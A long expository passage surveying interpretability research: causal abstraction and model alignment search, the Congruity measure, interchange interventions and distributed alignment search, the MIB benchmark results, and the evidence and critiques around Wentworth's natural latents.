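In causal abstraction, two networks share a concept if the same variable in a high-level model abstracts a part of each. Each network can have its own alignment with that variable, so the concept may sit in different neurons and take a different form. Each network must also use the concept, in the sense that intervening on the aligned part has the effects the high-level model predicts.

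Passing the test separately doesn't make the two networks' internal states interchangeable. Model alignment search, the method in Grant's paper, tests this by transplanting activity from one network into the other. It learns one matrix per network, which rotates and rescales that network's activations, and leaves the networks themselves unchanged. For a GRU that has counted seven tokens and another that has counted three, a transplant works as follows:

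1. Record the running state of each GRU.
2. Rotate each state with its own matrix, so that the information about the count lies in the first few coordinates.
3. Overwrite those coordinates in the second GRU's state with the values from the first.
4. Reverse the rotation, put the result into the second GRU, and let it continue.
5. Check whether it now gives seven responses instead of three.

Training adjusts the matrices so that as many transplants as possible succeed. It includes transplants in both directions between the networks, as well as transplants within each network, which help separate the count from irrelevant activity. Grant then scores the pair by interchange intervention accuracy in the worst-performing direction. An older method, model stitching, replaces the whole state of one network with a transformed state from another, usually in only one direction. Stitching worked almost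 perfectly even when the transformation could pass on only two dimensions. But it is a lenient test of whether two networks work alike, because it needs to find only one adequate state for each behaviour.

Transfer worked well in both directions between two GRUs that Grant trained from different random starting points. It worked poorly between a GRU and a transformer, although standard correlation-based measures suggested that their hidden states were similar. One would expect this if one network stores a running count and the other recomputes the count.

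GRUs also differed from one another when they learned different tasks. Grant compared the basic counting task with the remainder version and with one that rounds the count to the nearest multiple of 3. Using distributed alignment search, which matches a high-level variable to a rotated part of one network's activations, Grant found that a single numerical variable accounted for the behaviour within each kind of GRU. But that variable transferred less well between GRUs trained on different tasks. A researcher who studied each network alone might have concluded that they all had the same concept of number.

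Grant also ran a larger test on copies of a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, each trained further on either toxic or non-toxic text. Toxic copies transferred better to other toxic copies than to non-toxic ones. Non-toxic copies showed no significant difference, so the method did not separate the two groups cleanly. All the copies came from the same original model, which makes their internal states much easier to match than those of unrelated systems.

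Researchers can often record brain activity but not replace it, so Grant proposes a variant for comparisons with brains that learns from recordings. Grant simulated this situation with two GRUs, training without transplants into one of them, and the variant outperformed stitching. Checking the result on a real brain would still require stimulating it.

Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two networks run the same algorithm without first identifying it. They treat two algorithms as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their method, Congruity, makes variants of each network by altering components that play no part in its behaviour on the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then checks whether each network's internal representations are closer to those of its own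 variants or to those of the other network, measuring closeness by how easily a linear map converts one set of representations into the other.

If the two networks run the same algorithm, each should be about as close to the other network as to its own variant. The variant is then closer in half the comparisons, and the score is 1. The score is 0.5 if the variant is closer in three quarters of the comparisons, and 0 if it is closer in all of them.

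Sun and Toneva first tested Congruity on networks whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list first, and two look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm, they built a transformer by hand and generated 100 variants with different architectures and weights. Congruity scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between the sorting and counting algorithms. The scores therefore reflected both the broad difference in method and finer differences among the sorting algorithms.

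The next test used two families of language models, GPT-2 and Pythia, and sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that the two families solve this task with different circuits. Congruity averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. This agrees with the earlier findings, but the families also differ in architecture and training data, so a measure that only detected which family a model belongs to would have produced much the same pattern. The test with hand-built networks is better evidence because its variants had different architectures but the same algorithm.

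Congruity is also only partly causal, because it uses interventions to make the variants but compares them by the similarity of their representations. Sun and Toneva prove upper and lower bounds relating this similarity to the difference between the algorithms. The upper bound becomes loose when an algorithm is so abstract that very different networks implement it, and many human concepts may be abstract in this way.

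Other experiments suggest that a concept can have the same meaning in different networks but play a different role in how each one works. In *SharedSAE*, Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) trained one dictionary of features for four language models of about a billion parameters each. A feature is a recurring pattern of activity that tends to go with a recognisable concept. If a description fitted a feature well in one model, it tended to fit well in the others, with correlations of about 0.9. But the correlation between models was only 0.52 for scores of how well a feature detects its concept in text, and 0.48 for scores of how well it produces the concept in the output.

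The models still used some of the shared features in similar ways. Ognev and colleagues added 12 of these features to each model's activations, each at about the strength it reaches in the passages that activate it most. The related concepts then appeared 16 to 22 percentage points more often in each model's writing, while random features had almost no effect. Features for topics such as geology worked in all four models at twice that strength, but shared features that detect the names of months never worked in any of them. The training adjusted only the dictionary and the maps that connect it to each model, not the language models themselves. It favours features that the models have in common, so the results may overstate how similar the models are overall.

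An accurate translation also doesn't guarantee that the receiving network can use the result. In *A Negative Result on Cross-Model Activation Transfer in a Pythia Multi-Hop Setting*, Zhang and Xin (2026) learned a linear map from the activations of a small Pythia model to those of a larger one. The translated activations pointed in almost the same direction as the larger model's own, with a cosine similarity of about 0.97. When Zhang and Xin added them to the larger model's activations as it answered questions that need several steps of reasoning, its accuracy didn't clearly change from 8.8%. When they replaced the model's own activations with the translated ones, accuracy fell to 0.3%, and correcting the size of the translated activations raised it only to 0.8%.

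The larger model could rarely answer the questions in the first place, and it had already read the same text as the smaller one, so the translation could add little. But the damage from replacement shows that a 3% shortfall in similarity can leave out much of what a network needs. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found a similar gap on a small scale. Learned maps identified the right question from translated activations 45–50% of the time in three pairs of models, against 5% by chance, but inserting the activations detectably changed the output in only one pair.

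### Which theory predicts sharing and which detects it

Natural latents are better suited to predicting which concepts different minds will share. The structure of the counting task alone implies that any network with a single running state must encode the count. Causal abstraction makes no comparable prediction, since it defines what it means for two networks to share a variable but doesn't explain why they should learn the same one. Its strength is detecting whether networks use the same variable, which the joint distribution of the observables can't reveal.

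Researchers can measure congruity without first proposing a concept, and they can do the same with model alignment search when it transfers everything relevant to behaviour at once. Without a proposed concept, though, a high score shows that two networks work alike but doesn't identify the concept they share.

The theories can also be used together. Natural latents imply that a GRU trained on the basic counting task must encode the remainder after division by 4, because the count determines it. A GRU trained only on remainders has no such reason to encode the full count. This could explain why transfer between the two GRUs was poor in Grant's experiment. A difference in format could also explain it, because a rotation can't convert a count into a remainder.

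A transplant with more flexible maps could distinguish between these explanations. If the theory is right, some map should carry the remainder from the first GRU into the second. The theorem does not determine whether a map can also carry the full count from the second GRU into the first, because the second has ample room to store it. Finding such a map would be evidence against the informal argument that learners keep only the natural latent.

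## Interchange interventions: testing an algorithm against a neural network

Grant's transplants test whether two networks use a concept in the same way. Researchers more often copy activity within a single network to test whether it runs a particular algorithm. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on a base input but set some of its neurons to the values they had on a different input, called the source. They make the matching change in the algorithm and check whether the two outputs agree. Because the copied values come from a real run, each group of neurons stays in a state that some input produces, which adding noise or setting neurons to zero does not guarantee.

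### One intervention, step by step

The network that Geiger and colleagues built by hand for hierarchical equality is small enough to work through. It is easier to follow with one number for each shape instead of two, so let a triangle be 0, a square 1 and a pentagon 3. As in the thirteen-variable network for the same task, two hidden units compare each pair, and their sum is the distance between its two numbers. Call this distance p for the first pair and q for the second. The rest of the network then computes a score:

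|p − q| − 0.9(p + q)

The score is positive only if exactly one of the pairs matches. The network therefore outputs "false" when the score is positive and "true" otherwise.

Let the base input be triangle, triangle, triangle, square, and the source input be square, triangle, triangle, triangle. Exactly one pair matches in each, so the answer to both is "false". In the algorithm, B₁ records whether the first pair matches, and B₂ records whether the second pair does.

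| Units copied from the source | B₁ and B₂ in the algorithm | Algorithm's answer | Hidden units in the network | Score | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1, 0 | false | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | false |
| First pair's | 0, 0 | true | 1, 0, 0, 1 | −1.8 | true |
| Second pair's | 1, 1 | true | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0 | true |
| Both pairs' | 0, 1 | false | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | false |

Copying either pair's units changes the answer to "true", which is not the network's answer to either input on its own. The algorithm predicts this because the copied value of one variable matches the original value of the other.

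Some swaps should leave the answer unchanged. Suppose the base input is square, triangle, triangle, square, where neither pair matches and the answer is "true". Copying the first pair's units from an input that starts with a pentagon and a triangle raises p from 1 to 3. B₁ is 0 for both inputs, so the algorithm's answer stays the same. The network's score moves from −1.8 to −1.6, and its answer also stays the same. A network that responded to how different the shapes were, not just whether they differed, could have failed this test.

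The full test starts by running the network on all 81 possible inputs to check its ordinary behaviour. The next step is to run each of the 81 base inputs with B₁'s units set to the values they take on each of the 81 source inputs. This requires 81² = 6,561 interventions, and B₂ requires as many. Setting B₁ and B₂ together, from separate sources, requires another 81³. Nobody can run every combination for a language model, so researchers test a sample.

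### Interchange intervention accuracy

To write interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) in the notation for exact transformations, let L be the network, H the algorithm, and P the distribution from which the researcher draws interventions:

IIA = probability, for I drawn from P, that τ(Solve(L under I)) and Solve(H under ω(I)) have the same output

If the distance used to measure an approximate abstraction's error is 0 when the outputs agree and 1 when they don't, the average error is 1 − IIA. Geiger and colleagues note that if the base and the source are always the same input, the interventions change nothing and IIA reduces to ordinary task accuracy.

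A score of 50% or 60% is possible even when the chosen neurons don't encode the variable being tested. Suppose a network solves hierarchical equality perfectly and the researcher draws bases and sources at random to test B₁. The two items in the first pair match in a third of inputs, so B₁ differs between base and source with probability 2 × 1/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. In the other 5/9 of cases, the algorithm predicts no change in the output. Copying neurons that have no effect on the output would therefore score 56%.

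Copying too much gives the same score. If the researcher copies a whole layer, the network gives the source input's answer, which is correct only when B₂ is the same in both inputs. This also happens 5/9 of the time. The score can be well above 56% only if the copied part encodes B₁ but not B₂.

### Searching for a variable inside a trained network

The builders of the hand-made network knew which neurons to copy. In a trained network, researchers at first had to try one group of neurons after another, which was slow and assumed that each variable had its own neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which removed both limitations.

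The earlier network that stores its two inputs after a rotation of 20 degrees shows why the second limit matters. Suppose it outputs "true" when its two hidden units add up to more than 1.8, which happens only when both inputs are 1. A researcher wrongly guesses that the first hidden unit stores the first input. Copying that unit gives the wrong answer for only one of the 16 possible pairs of base and source, so the guess still has an IIA of 94%. If the researcher reverses the rotation before copying and restores it afterwards, all 16 pairs give the right answer.

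DAS learns such a rotation from examples:

1. Choose a variable in the algorithm, a layer of the network and, for a language model, a token position. Choose k, the number of dimensions that the variable may occupy.
2. Start with a random rotation of the activations at that location.
3. Run the network on a base input and a source input, and rotate both sets of activations.
4. Replace the first k rotated coordinates of the base with those of the source, rotate back, and let the network finish its run.
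5. Make the same swap in the algorithm, and use the algorithm's answer as the target. Adjust the rotation to make the network more likely to give that answer.
6. After many such steps, measure IIA on pairs of inputs that played no part in the training.
7. Repeat for other layers, positions and values of k.

Let Q be the matrix whose columns are the k directions that DAS has learned. Steps 3 and 4 then amount to

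h_new = h_base + QQᵀ(h_source − h_base)

The part of the activations that lies along those directions comes from the source, and everything else stays as it was in the base.

DAS trains only the rotation and keeps the network's weights fixed. It can't optimise IIA directly by gradient descent, because a small change to the rotation usually leaves every answer the same, and IIA jumps when an answer does change. DAS instead minimises cross-entropy, which falls smoothly as the network gives more probability to the target answer.

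Several variants each change one part of this method. Boundless DAS learns the number of dimensions along with the rotation. Multi-task DAS trains on several variables at once, so that a swap changes the intended variable and leaves the others alone. Desiderata-based masking uses a fixed set of features, such as individual neurons, and learns which to copy.

In interchange intervention training, the researcher chooses in advance which part of the network should correspond to each variable, then trains the network's weights until the swaps give the algorithm's answers. DAS uses the same objective, but keeps the weights fixed and searches for the parts that correspond to the variables. A network with a known algorithm is useful for checking other methods. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) trained one so that they could compare the circuits that various methods find with the correct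 one.

### Activation patching and causal scrubbing

Many interpretability researchers use interchange interventions under the name "activation patching". Geiger and colleagues propose treating the two terms as synonyms, although some researchers also use "activation patching" for replacing activations with noise or zeros. A typical patching study tests a simple algorithm with one variable between input and output. If copying a group of neurons' activations from the source input makes the network give the source input's answer, then everything in the input that matters to the answer passes through that group.

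A circuit is a small set of components that is enough to perform a task. To test a proposed circuit, researchers apply the operation to every component outside it, giving each one its value from a different input. If the circuit is complete, the network's answer should barely change.

Causal scrubbing, which researchers at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, also tests whether answers stay the same, and it uses the algorithm to choose the source inputs. For example, B₁ is 1 for the base input triangle, triangle, triangle, square. The researcher replaces the values flowing into and out of B₁'s neurons with those from random inputs for which B₁ is also 1, such as one that starts with two pentagons. For connections that the algorithm treats as irrelevant, the values can come from any input. If the algorithm is right, the network should perform as well as before. The faithfulness score is the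 share of its performance that remains.

Geiger and colleagues describe causal scrubbing as a causal abstraction whose high-level model has only three variables: the input, the output, and a binary variable for whether the network has been scrubbed. The abstraction holds if the output is the same either way. Causal scrubbing doesn't intervene on the proposed algorithm itself, so it never tests whether changing B₁ from 1 to 0 has the effect that the algorithm predicts. But it disturbs every connection in the network at once, while a typical IIA test replaces one or two variables.

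### The first results

The earliest studies, in 2020 and 2021, used neural networks trained for natural language inference, the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. These studies came before DAS and compared high-level variables with groups of whole neurons.

The 2023 paper that introduced DAS reported two perfect scores. In the first experiment, Geiger and colleagues trained a small network on hierarchical equality using only inputs and correct answers. DAS found one part of the network that matched B₁ and another that matched B₂, with an IIA of 100%. The tree-shaped algorithm therefore describes this network, although nobody designed the network to run it.

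The second experiment returned to natural language inference. The two sentences in each example differed in only one word, so the answer depended on how the two differing words were related. "Dog", for instance, entails "mammal". Geiger and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained language model until it solved the task perfectly. They proposed an algorithm with one intermediate variable, whether the first word entails the second, and IIA was again 100%.

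The two results have different explanations. In the language model, the subspace for entailment could be split into one part that stored the first word and another that stored the second. Copying both words also copies the relation between them, so the swap succeeds even if the network hasn't yet computed that relation. In the hierarchical equality network, the subspace for B₁ couldn't be split into a part for each shape. By that point the network had computed whether the shapes matched and no longer stored the shapes themselves there.

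In the same year, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues applied boundless DAS to Alpaca, an instruction-following language model, on a price-comparison task. This extended the method from small networks trained for one task to a general-purpose model.

### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

Early studies each chose their own tasks and measures, so their results did not show whether one method was better than another. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) uses the same tasks, proposed algorithms and input pairs for every method. Mueller and colleagues tested five methods of locating a variable, mainly on the open models Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion parameters), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). They left out every example that the model answered wrongly, so a low score reflects a poor match with the algorithm rather than the model's failure at the task.

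In one task, the model answers multiple-choice questions. The proposed algorithm first finds the position of the correct choice, from 1 to 4, and then looks up the letter at that position. The source question uses different letters and has its answer in a different position, so that the effects of these two variables can be distinguished. Suppose the base question has choices A to D with the answer at D, and the source has choices Q, R, S and T with the answer at R. Copying the position from the source should make the model answer B, the base question's second letter, while copying the letter should make it answer R.

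Another task is two-digit addition, where the algorithm has a variable that records whether to carry the one. If the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, copying "no carry" from the source into the base should change the answer from 42 to 32. The third task uses a dataset called RAVEL, in which the model completes sentences about the country, continent or language of a city. Copying one of these facts from another city should change the model's answers about that fact but not about the other two.

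The table gives IIA for Llama-3.1, in percent, at each method's best layer. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that represents activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A learned mask determined which neurons and which SAE features were copied.

| Variable | All activations at one position | Selected neurons | Selected SAE features | DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
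| Position of the answer, questions about an object's colour | 68 | 73 | 65 | 91 |
| Position of the answer, school science questions | 72 | 82 | 67 | 84 |
| Carry the one | 45 | 58 | 55 | 65 |
| Continent of a city | 62 | 80 | 72 | 83 |
| Country of a city | 53 | 59 | 57 | 64 |
| Language of a city | 57 | 64 | 57 | 70 |

The table omits the letter of the answer because nearly every method located it almost perfectly. In at least one layer, copying all the activations at one position scored 100% on both sets of questions. This is expected where the model has already computed the letter and the position of the choice no longer matters.

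DAS had the best score in every row, and its lead was largest for the position of the answer in the simplest questions. This is partly expected, since DAS can build whatever directions fit the proposed variable, while the other methods have to choose from existing features. More surprisingly, Mueller and colleagues found SAE features no better than plain neurons for locating these variables, although many researchers had hoped that SAE features would correspond to the units in which a model computes.

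Half of the prompts about cities ask about a fact other than the one copied, and the intervention should leave the answers to those prompts unchanged. An intervention that did nothing would therefore score at least 50%, so the score of 64% for the country is weak evidence that DAS has isolated the country.

The methods failed most clearly on carrying the one. Mueller and colleagues judged the scores for Gemma-2 (35% for DAS and 43% for selected neurons) to be no better than chance, and saw only faint signs of success in Llama-3.1. They suggested that the models differ because Llama-3.1 encodes a two-digit number as a single token and Gemma-2 doesn't.

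Perhaps neither model has a variable for carrying the one, even when its sums are right. Or the variable may exist in a form that no rotation can separate from the rest of the representation. We can't tell from the low scores which is true, but they show that the test can reject an algorithm that most people would have thought plausible, since it is how they learned to add on paper.

For the task of completing "John gave the drink to", the benchmark compares the scores that GPT-2 and the algorithm assign to an answer, not just the answers. With DAS, the average squared difference between the scores was 2.20 for the position of the repeated name and 2.08 for the name itself. When the researchers copied whole activation vectors instead, the differences were 2.45 and 2.82. A smaller difference means a closer match, so DAS again did best, though by only a small margin for the position.

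*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used the benchmark, which remains open to new methods. Only one team entered the part on causal variables. It extended DAS with functions that can bend the activation space as well as rotate it. On Llama-3.1, the simpler of its two methods raised the best score from 83% to 89% for a city's continent, from 64% to 79% for its country, and from 70% to 79% for its language. The more flexible method raised the score for the position of a multiple-choice answer from 91% to 94%.

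The score for the carry-the-one variable stayed at 65% with the simpler method, and the team reported no score for the more flexible one. The results therefore didn't support the idea that the variable is present in a nonlinear form, though this was a small trial of two methods by one team. Arad and colleagues also warn that a flexible enough function may find variables that the model doesn't use, and they ask for further checks before anyone treats the gains as discoveries about the models.

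### Sorting inputs by where the algorithm holds

An IIA of 78% could mean that the algorithm is slightly wrong for every input, or exactly right for most inputs and useless for the rest. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a method that distinguishes these cases by sorting the inputs.

Li and colleagues keep only the inputs the network answers correctly and treat each one as a point in a graph. Two points are linked if swapping the proposed variable between them, in either direction, always produces the answer the algorithm predicts. If every pair of inputs in a group is linked, the algorithm holds exactly on that group. Finding the largest such group is too slow in general, so they accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. They build each group by starting from a well-connected input and adding others one at a time. They then train a classifier to predict which group a new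 input belongs to.

Their first example is a version of GPT-2 that they trained on a logic problem. The answer is "true" if conditions A and B both hold, or if condition C holds. Each condition requires either that two particular tokens be equal or that they be different. The model got 99.7% of the answers right.

Li and colleagues began with a deliberately crude algorithm whose only variable was the final answer. At one location in the middle of the network, DAS matched this variable with an IIA of about 78%. The sorting produced one group in which A and B never both held, so the answer depended only on C, and another in which both always held. This suggests that the location stores C rather than the answer.

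A calculation supports that reading. If the location stores only C, copying it gives the wrong answer only when C is false in the source and "A and B" differs between the two inputs. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the others, this happens with probability 1/2 × 2 × 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. The expected IIA is then 81%, close to the observed 78%.

Li and colleagues added "A and B" to the algorithm as a separate variable, and DAS located it almost perfectly at a later token. At an earlier token the match was only partial, and sorting the inputs there separated those where A held from those where it didn't. In two rounds, they thus got from the final answer to the complete algorithm. They also ruled out an alternative algorithm with the same outputs, in which the model checks "A or C" and "B or C" and requires both.

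The second example tests a hypothesis about how Gemma-2 keeps track of who did what. The model reads ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and then answers a question like "Who filled a cup?". According to the hypothesis, the model finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then looks up the name at that position. Only 24% of the pairs of inputs had a link. The hypothesis held when the question was about one of the first three statements or the last, and failed for the six in between.

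Earlier researchers had found the same weakness by checking each position by hand, so this example mainly confirms that the sorting works. But the boundary depends on more than position, since a rule based only on the position of the statement picked out inputs with an IIA of 90%, while a classifier that used the model's SAE features reached 98%.

In the third example, Li and colleagues used multi-task DAS to isolate a city's language in Llama-3.1 and got an IIA of only 14.3% on new inputs. This isn't directly comparable with the benchmark's 70% for the same variable, because the training methods differed and half of the benchmark's prompts call for no change. The sorting produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%, and a large remainder where almost every swap failed.

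Those high scores are less impressive than they seem. Swapping the language between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so an intervention with no effect would also pass. It would also pass in the logic problem's second group, where A and B always hold and every answer is "true". The logic problem's other group and the outer statements in the Gemma-2 task are better evidence, because many swaps within them should and do change the answer.

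Li and colleagues acknowledge that someone still has to choose the task and propose a first algorithm. Most of their examples involve one variable at a time. With several interacting variables, small errors could add up until no large group of inputs passes the test.

### What researchers use the tests for

Most uses of interchange interventions so far are in research. Researchers can use them to choose between two algorithms that give the same outputs, as in the logic problem, and to rank other interpretability methods, as in the benchmark's comparison of SAEs with neurons. The classifiers from the sorting method could have a more practical use, flagging new inputs to which an explanation of the model probably doesn't apply.

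A successful test also provides a way to control a network. Someone who knows which subspace holds the position of a multiple-choice answer can change the model's choice by changing that subspace. Activation steering doesn't require this knowledge. Researchers add a fixed vector to a model's activations to push its writing in some direction. Geiger and colleagues point out that this can work even on activations that are the same for every input. Such activations can't store anything about the input, and an interchange intervention on them would have no effect because the base and source values are identical.

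The tests require full access to a model's activations, which outside researchers have only for open models. The largest model in both the benchmark and the sorting study is Llama-3.1 with 8 billion parameters. Meta released it in 2024, and it is far less capable than the leading models of 2026.

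## The evidence for natural latents in data and trained models

Interchange interventions give researchers a standard way to check whether a network implements a given algorithm. No comparable method is established for natural latents, although Wentworth has described the hypothesis behind them as mainly empirical: many different minds learn the same abstractions. Experiments can't refute the theorems, which are mathematical, but they could refute the claims that everyday things have good natural latents, that trained networks represent those latents, or that human concepts correspond to them.

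### What a direct test requires

A researcher chooses two parts of a system, such as two patches of a photograph, and proposes a latent, such as the colour of the light. She then estimates the mediation error and the two redundancy errors in bits. Their sum must be small compared with the latent's own entropy, since an error of 0.1 bits is minor for a latent with 4 bits of entropy but disqualifies one with 0.1 bits. The sum must also be lower than the total error of a constant latent, which equals the information that the two parts share.

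Suppose Bob's green line differs from Alice's in 1% of their pictures. Using Alice's line as the latent gives a total error of 0.08 bits, compared with 0.92 for a constant, so it passes easily. For the two lamps, the total error is 0.94 bits for the hidden switch, 0.68 for the state of lamp X, and only 0.32 for a constant. The switch therefore fails, even though it exists and controls both lamps.

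Wentworth expects that researchers applying the test to a trained network will usually find a candidate variable by whatever method is convenient, then check whether it meets the two conditions. When a reader asked whether to do this by sampling data or by analysing the network's mechanism, Wentworth called it a big open question.

Sampling is difficult because networks have so many possible states. Suppose two parts each consist of ten neurons that are on or off with equal probability, the latent is a fair binary variable, and the parts are independent given the latent. A researcher who counts how often each combination occurs in a million samples will still find about 1.5 bits of shared information. There are about two million possible combinations, so chance coincidences look like dependence. Reducing this false signal to 0.015 bits would take about 100 million samples. A layer of a language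 model can have thousands of neurons, each with a continuous range of values. Better estimators exist, but they rely on assumptions about the distribution.

Redundancy is easier to establish than mediation. If a classifier can predict the latent from one part, its average loss on new data, in bits, estimates an upper bound on the redundancy error. Mediation requires showing that one part gives no further information about the other once the latent is known. A predictor that finds such information refutes mediation, but failing to find any doesn't establish it, because the predictor may be too weak. So if a probe can read a concept from either half of an image, that supports redundancy but leaves mediation untested.

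### Wentworth and Lorell's experiments

Wentworth's best early result came from a small network that turns a list of numbers into an image of a handwritten digit. He calculated how much each pixel changes when each input number changes slightly, then used a standard matrix decomposition to find the combinations of inputs that most affect a given patch of the image.

If natural abstractions exist in these images, non-adjacent patches should depend strongly on the same few combinations of inputs and have little else in common. Wentworth found that this was "basically correct". He also found inputs that made two separately trained generators produce nearly the same image, and the ways that image could vary were roughly the same in both.

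Wentworth described this as rough heuristic testing, not a test of carefully derived predictions. It covers only small changes around particular images, and the errors are not measured in bits. If the latent includes all the generator's inputs, mediation is automatic, because the inputs determine every pixel. The more informative finding is that a few combinations account for most of what distant patches share. The agreement between generators could reflect the images they were both trained on, and Wentworth noted that he learned little from it about their internal workings. An earlier experiment on a digit classifier was less successful, because a handful of images that the network misclassified, or only just got right, dominated all the effects.

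*The Plan − 2024 Update*, Wentworth's annual report, describes a more ambitious attempt that began in late 2023. He and Lorell spent three to four months trying to build an image editor that would let users edit natural latents found inside a standard image generator. They hoped each edit would change something a person recognises. They deliberately took the easiest and crudest route at every step. The editor didn't work very well, and Wentworth considers the project a major mistake, mainly because they learned so little from the failure. The results were about as good as those from the digit generator, but the goal was harder, because they now wanted to move one person's head rather than make just any natural change.

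The pair then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. A good theory of which summaries matter at each scale could let simulations run with much less computation, but the work produced nothing notable. At the end of 2024 they were working on another image generator. They prefer image models to language models because pixels have a simpler relationship to physical objects than words do. Several commenters on the report disputed this choice.

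A year later, in *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth wrote that their main focus had moved on from natural latents. He still considers them a major foothold, but says they reveal more about what information a system must pass around than about how it represents that information. This makes the theory harder to test in practice, because it offers little guidance on where in a network to look.

None of these projects is a direct test as described above. The only worked numerical example in Wentworth and Lorell's 2025 paper, Carol's coin, is calculated from an assumed distribution. Neither annual report describes anyone measuring mediation and redundancy errors in a trained network. Readers have suggested experiments that would come closer. In one, researchers would train several networks to produce variables that make parts of their input independent, with a penalty for unnecessary information.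 They would then check whether the networks find the same variables as each other and as human scientists.

### Interpretable features, merging and similar representations

Wentworth and Lorell rely on other people's findings about neural networks, and on how quickly babies learn words, to argue that minds converge on the same concepts.

Their first piece of evidence is that networks contain structure people can interpret, and they cite work by Cunningham and colleagues on sparse autoencoders. If a feature responds to text about geology, the network has probably learned something related to a human concept. But this doesn't show that the feature accounts for everything two parts of a text share, or that either part alone reveals the feature. Wentworth himself wrote in 2024 that sparse features are probably far from covering all the patterns that matter.

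The second piece of evidence is that people can often merge networks successfully by combining their weights. The supporting citation is a 2024 blog post about merging fine-tuned language models. Such models usually start as copies of the same original, so they may have inherited compatible representations from it. Merging would be stronger evidence if it worked as well on networks trained separately from the start.

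The third is *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), in which Huh and colleagues argue that different networks are converging on a shared representation of reality. As evidence, they compare how networks arrange the same data, in particular which items each network places close together.

Representations can be similar in this way without meeting either condition for a natural latent. If two networks each store a complete copy of Alice's picture in the same format, including her purple lines, their representations are identical. But redundancy fails, because Bob's picture doesn't reveal Alice's purple lines. If both networks store only one of her purple lines, their representations are still identical, but mediation fails too.

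Two networks can also share a natural latent but look dissimilar. Suppose the pictures share two independent green lines, A and B. One network records A as 0 or 1 and B as 0 or 3, while the other records A as 0 or 3 and B as 0 or 1. Each network's state determines the other's. But the nearest neighbour of each of the four combinations differs only in A in the first network and only in B in the second. A similarity score based on shared nearest neighbours would therefore be zero.

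The wider evidence on convergence was already mixed in 2023, when Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed it in *Natural Abstractions*. Image networks often develop similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order. But an early study found features that appeared in one network but not others, and separate training runs of the language model BERT generalised differently. In a study Chan had worked on, small networks trained on a mathematical task learned different representations in different orders, even when they had the same architecture and saw the data in the same order.

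A later paper, *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations* (2024), offers a different explanation for similarity. Image networks trained on synthetic pictures to estimate a few spatial properties matched activity in the ventral stream, the brain's pathway for recognising objects, almost as well as networks trained on natural images. Networks trained on different targets also learned similar representations. The proposed explanation is that when other properties vary in the training images, networks learn to represent those properties too instead of ignoring them.

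This supports convergence, but it fits poorly with one of Wentworth and Lorell's arguments for it. They expect systems with limited bandwidth to keep the smallest mediator, whereas these networks seem to resemble one another partly because they keep information their task doesn't require. Both can be true if the networks had plenty of spare capacity, but then limited bandwidth doesn't explain their similarity.

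Similarity is also hard to measure. Researchers who compare networks with people often fit a linear map from a network's activations to human judgements, such as which of three objects is the odd one out. One group has warned that this map is so flexible that it may predict the judgements accurately even when the network and people represent the objects differently. To test for this, the group generates artificial judgements from one network and checks whether the comparison identifies that network as the source. Grant's comparison of a GRU with a transformer raised a similar doubt about standard measures.

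*An Ontology of Representations* (2026), an essay on the limits of universality, treats Wentworth's hypothesis and Huh and colleagues' as versions of the same "seductive" intuition, that any capable intelligence must discover the same natural divisions in reality. Supporters of the programme also group the two together, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions*, a directory entry for this line of research, lists the paper by Huh and colleagues among its outputs. But Huh and colleagues' hypothesis could be true even if Wentworth's is false, since networks might converge on representations that don't satisfy mediation or redundancy.

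### Criticism before and after the 2025 theorems

In March 2023, before Wentworth and Lorell had developed natural latents in their present form, Chan, Lang and Jenner published a detailed review of Wentworth's programme. Another detailed review appeared that month, by a researcher who had independently hoped for such a theory but found Wentworth's technical ideas "oversold and underwhelming" on close inspection. Later work has answered some of the reviews' complaints, but not the main empirical one.

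| Complaint in 2023 | Wentworth's response at the time | Position since the 2025 paper |
|---|---|---|
| The theorems apply only in infinite limits | Agreed | Answered for two or more observables, with explicit errors |
| The definitions depend on how people divide the world into variables | Disagreed | Open, since the translation theorem assumes an agreed division |
| The results ignore how minds encode information | Agreed | Open |
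| No theorem shows that minds will learn natural abstractions | Agreed | Open, with only an informal argument |
| The proofs are too informal | Agreed in part | Largely answered for the main theorems |
| There are too few experiments | Defended his approach | Open |

The second reviewer considered the first complaint fatal. One of Wentworth's theorems at the time described what distant variables share in an infinite collection, and the reviewer found that it gave no useful approximation for a finite one. It therefore couldn't explain a concept like "window", because there are only finitely many windows. He thought someone could probably repair the theorem. The 2025 theorems supply bounds for finite systems, so this objection no longer applies. His larger question is still open, because energy in a gas is an unusually well-behaved example and nobody has shown that the conditions hold, even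 approximately, for windows.

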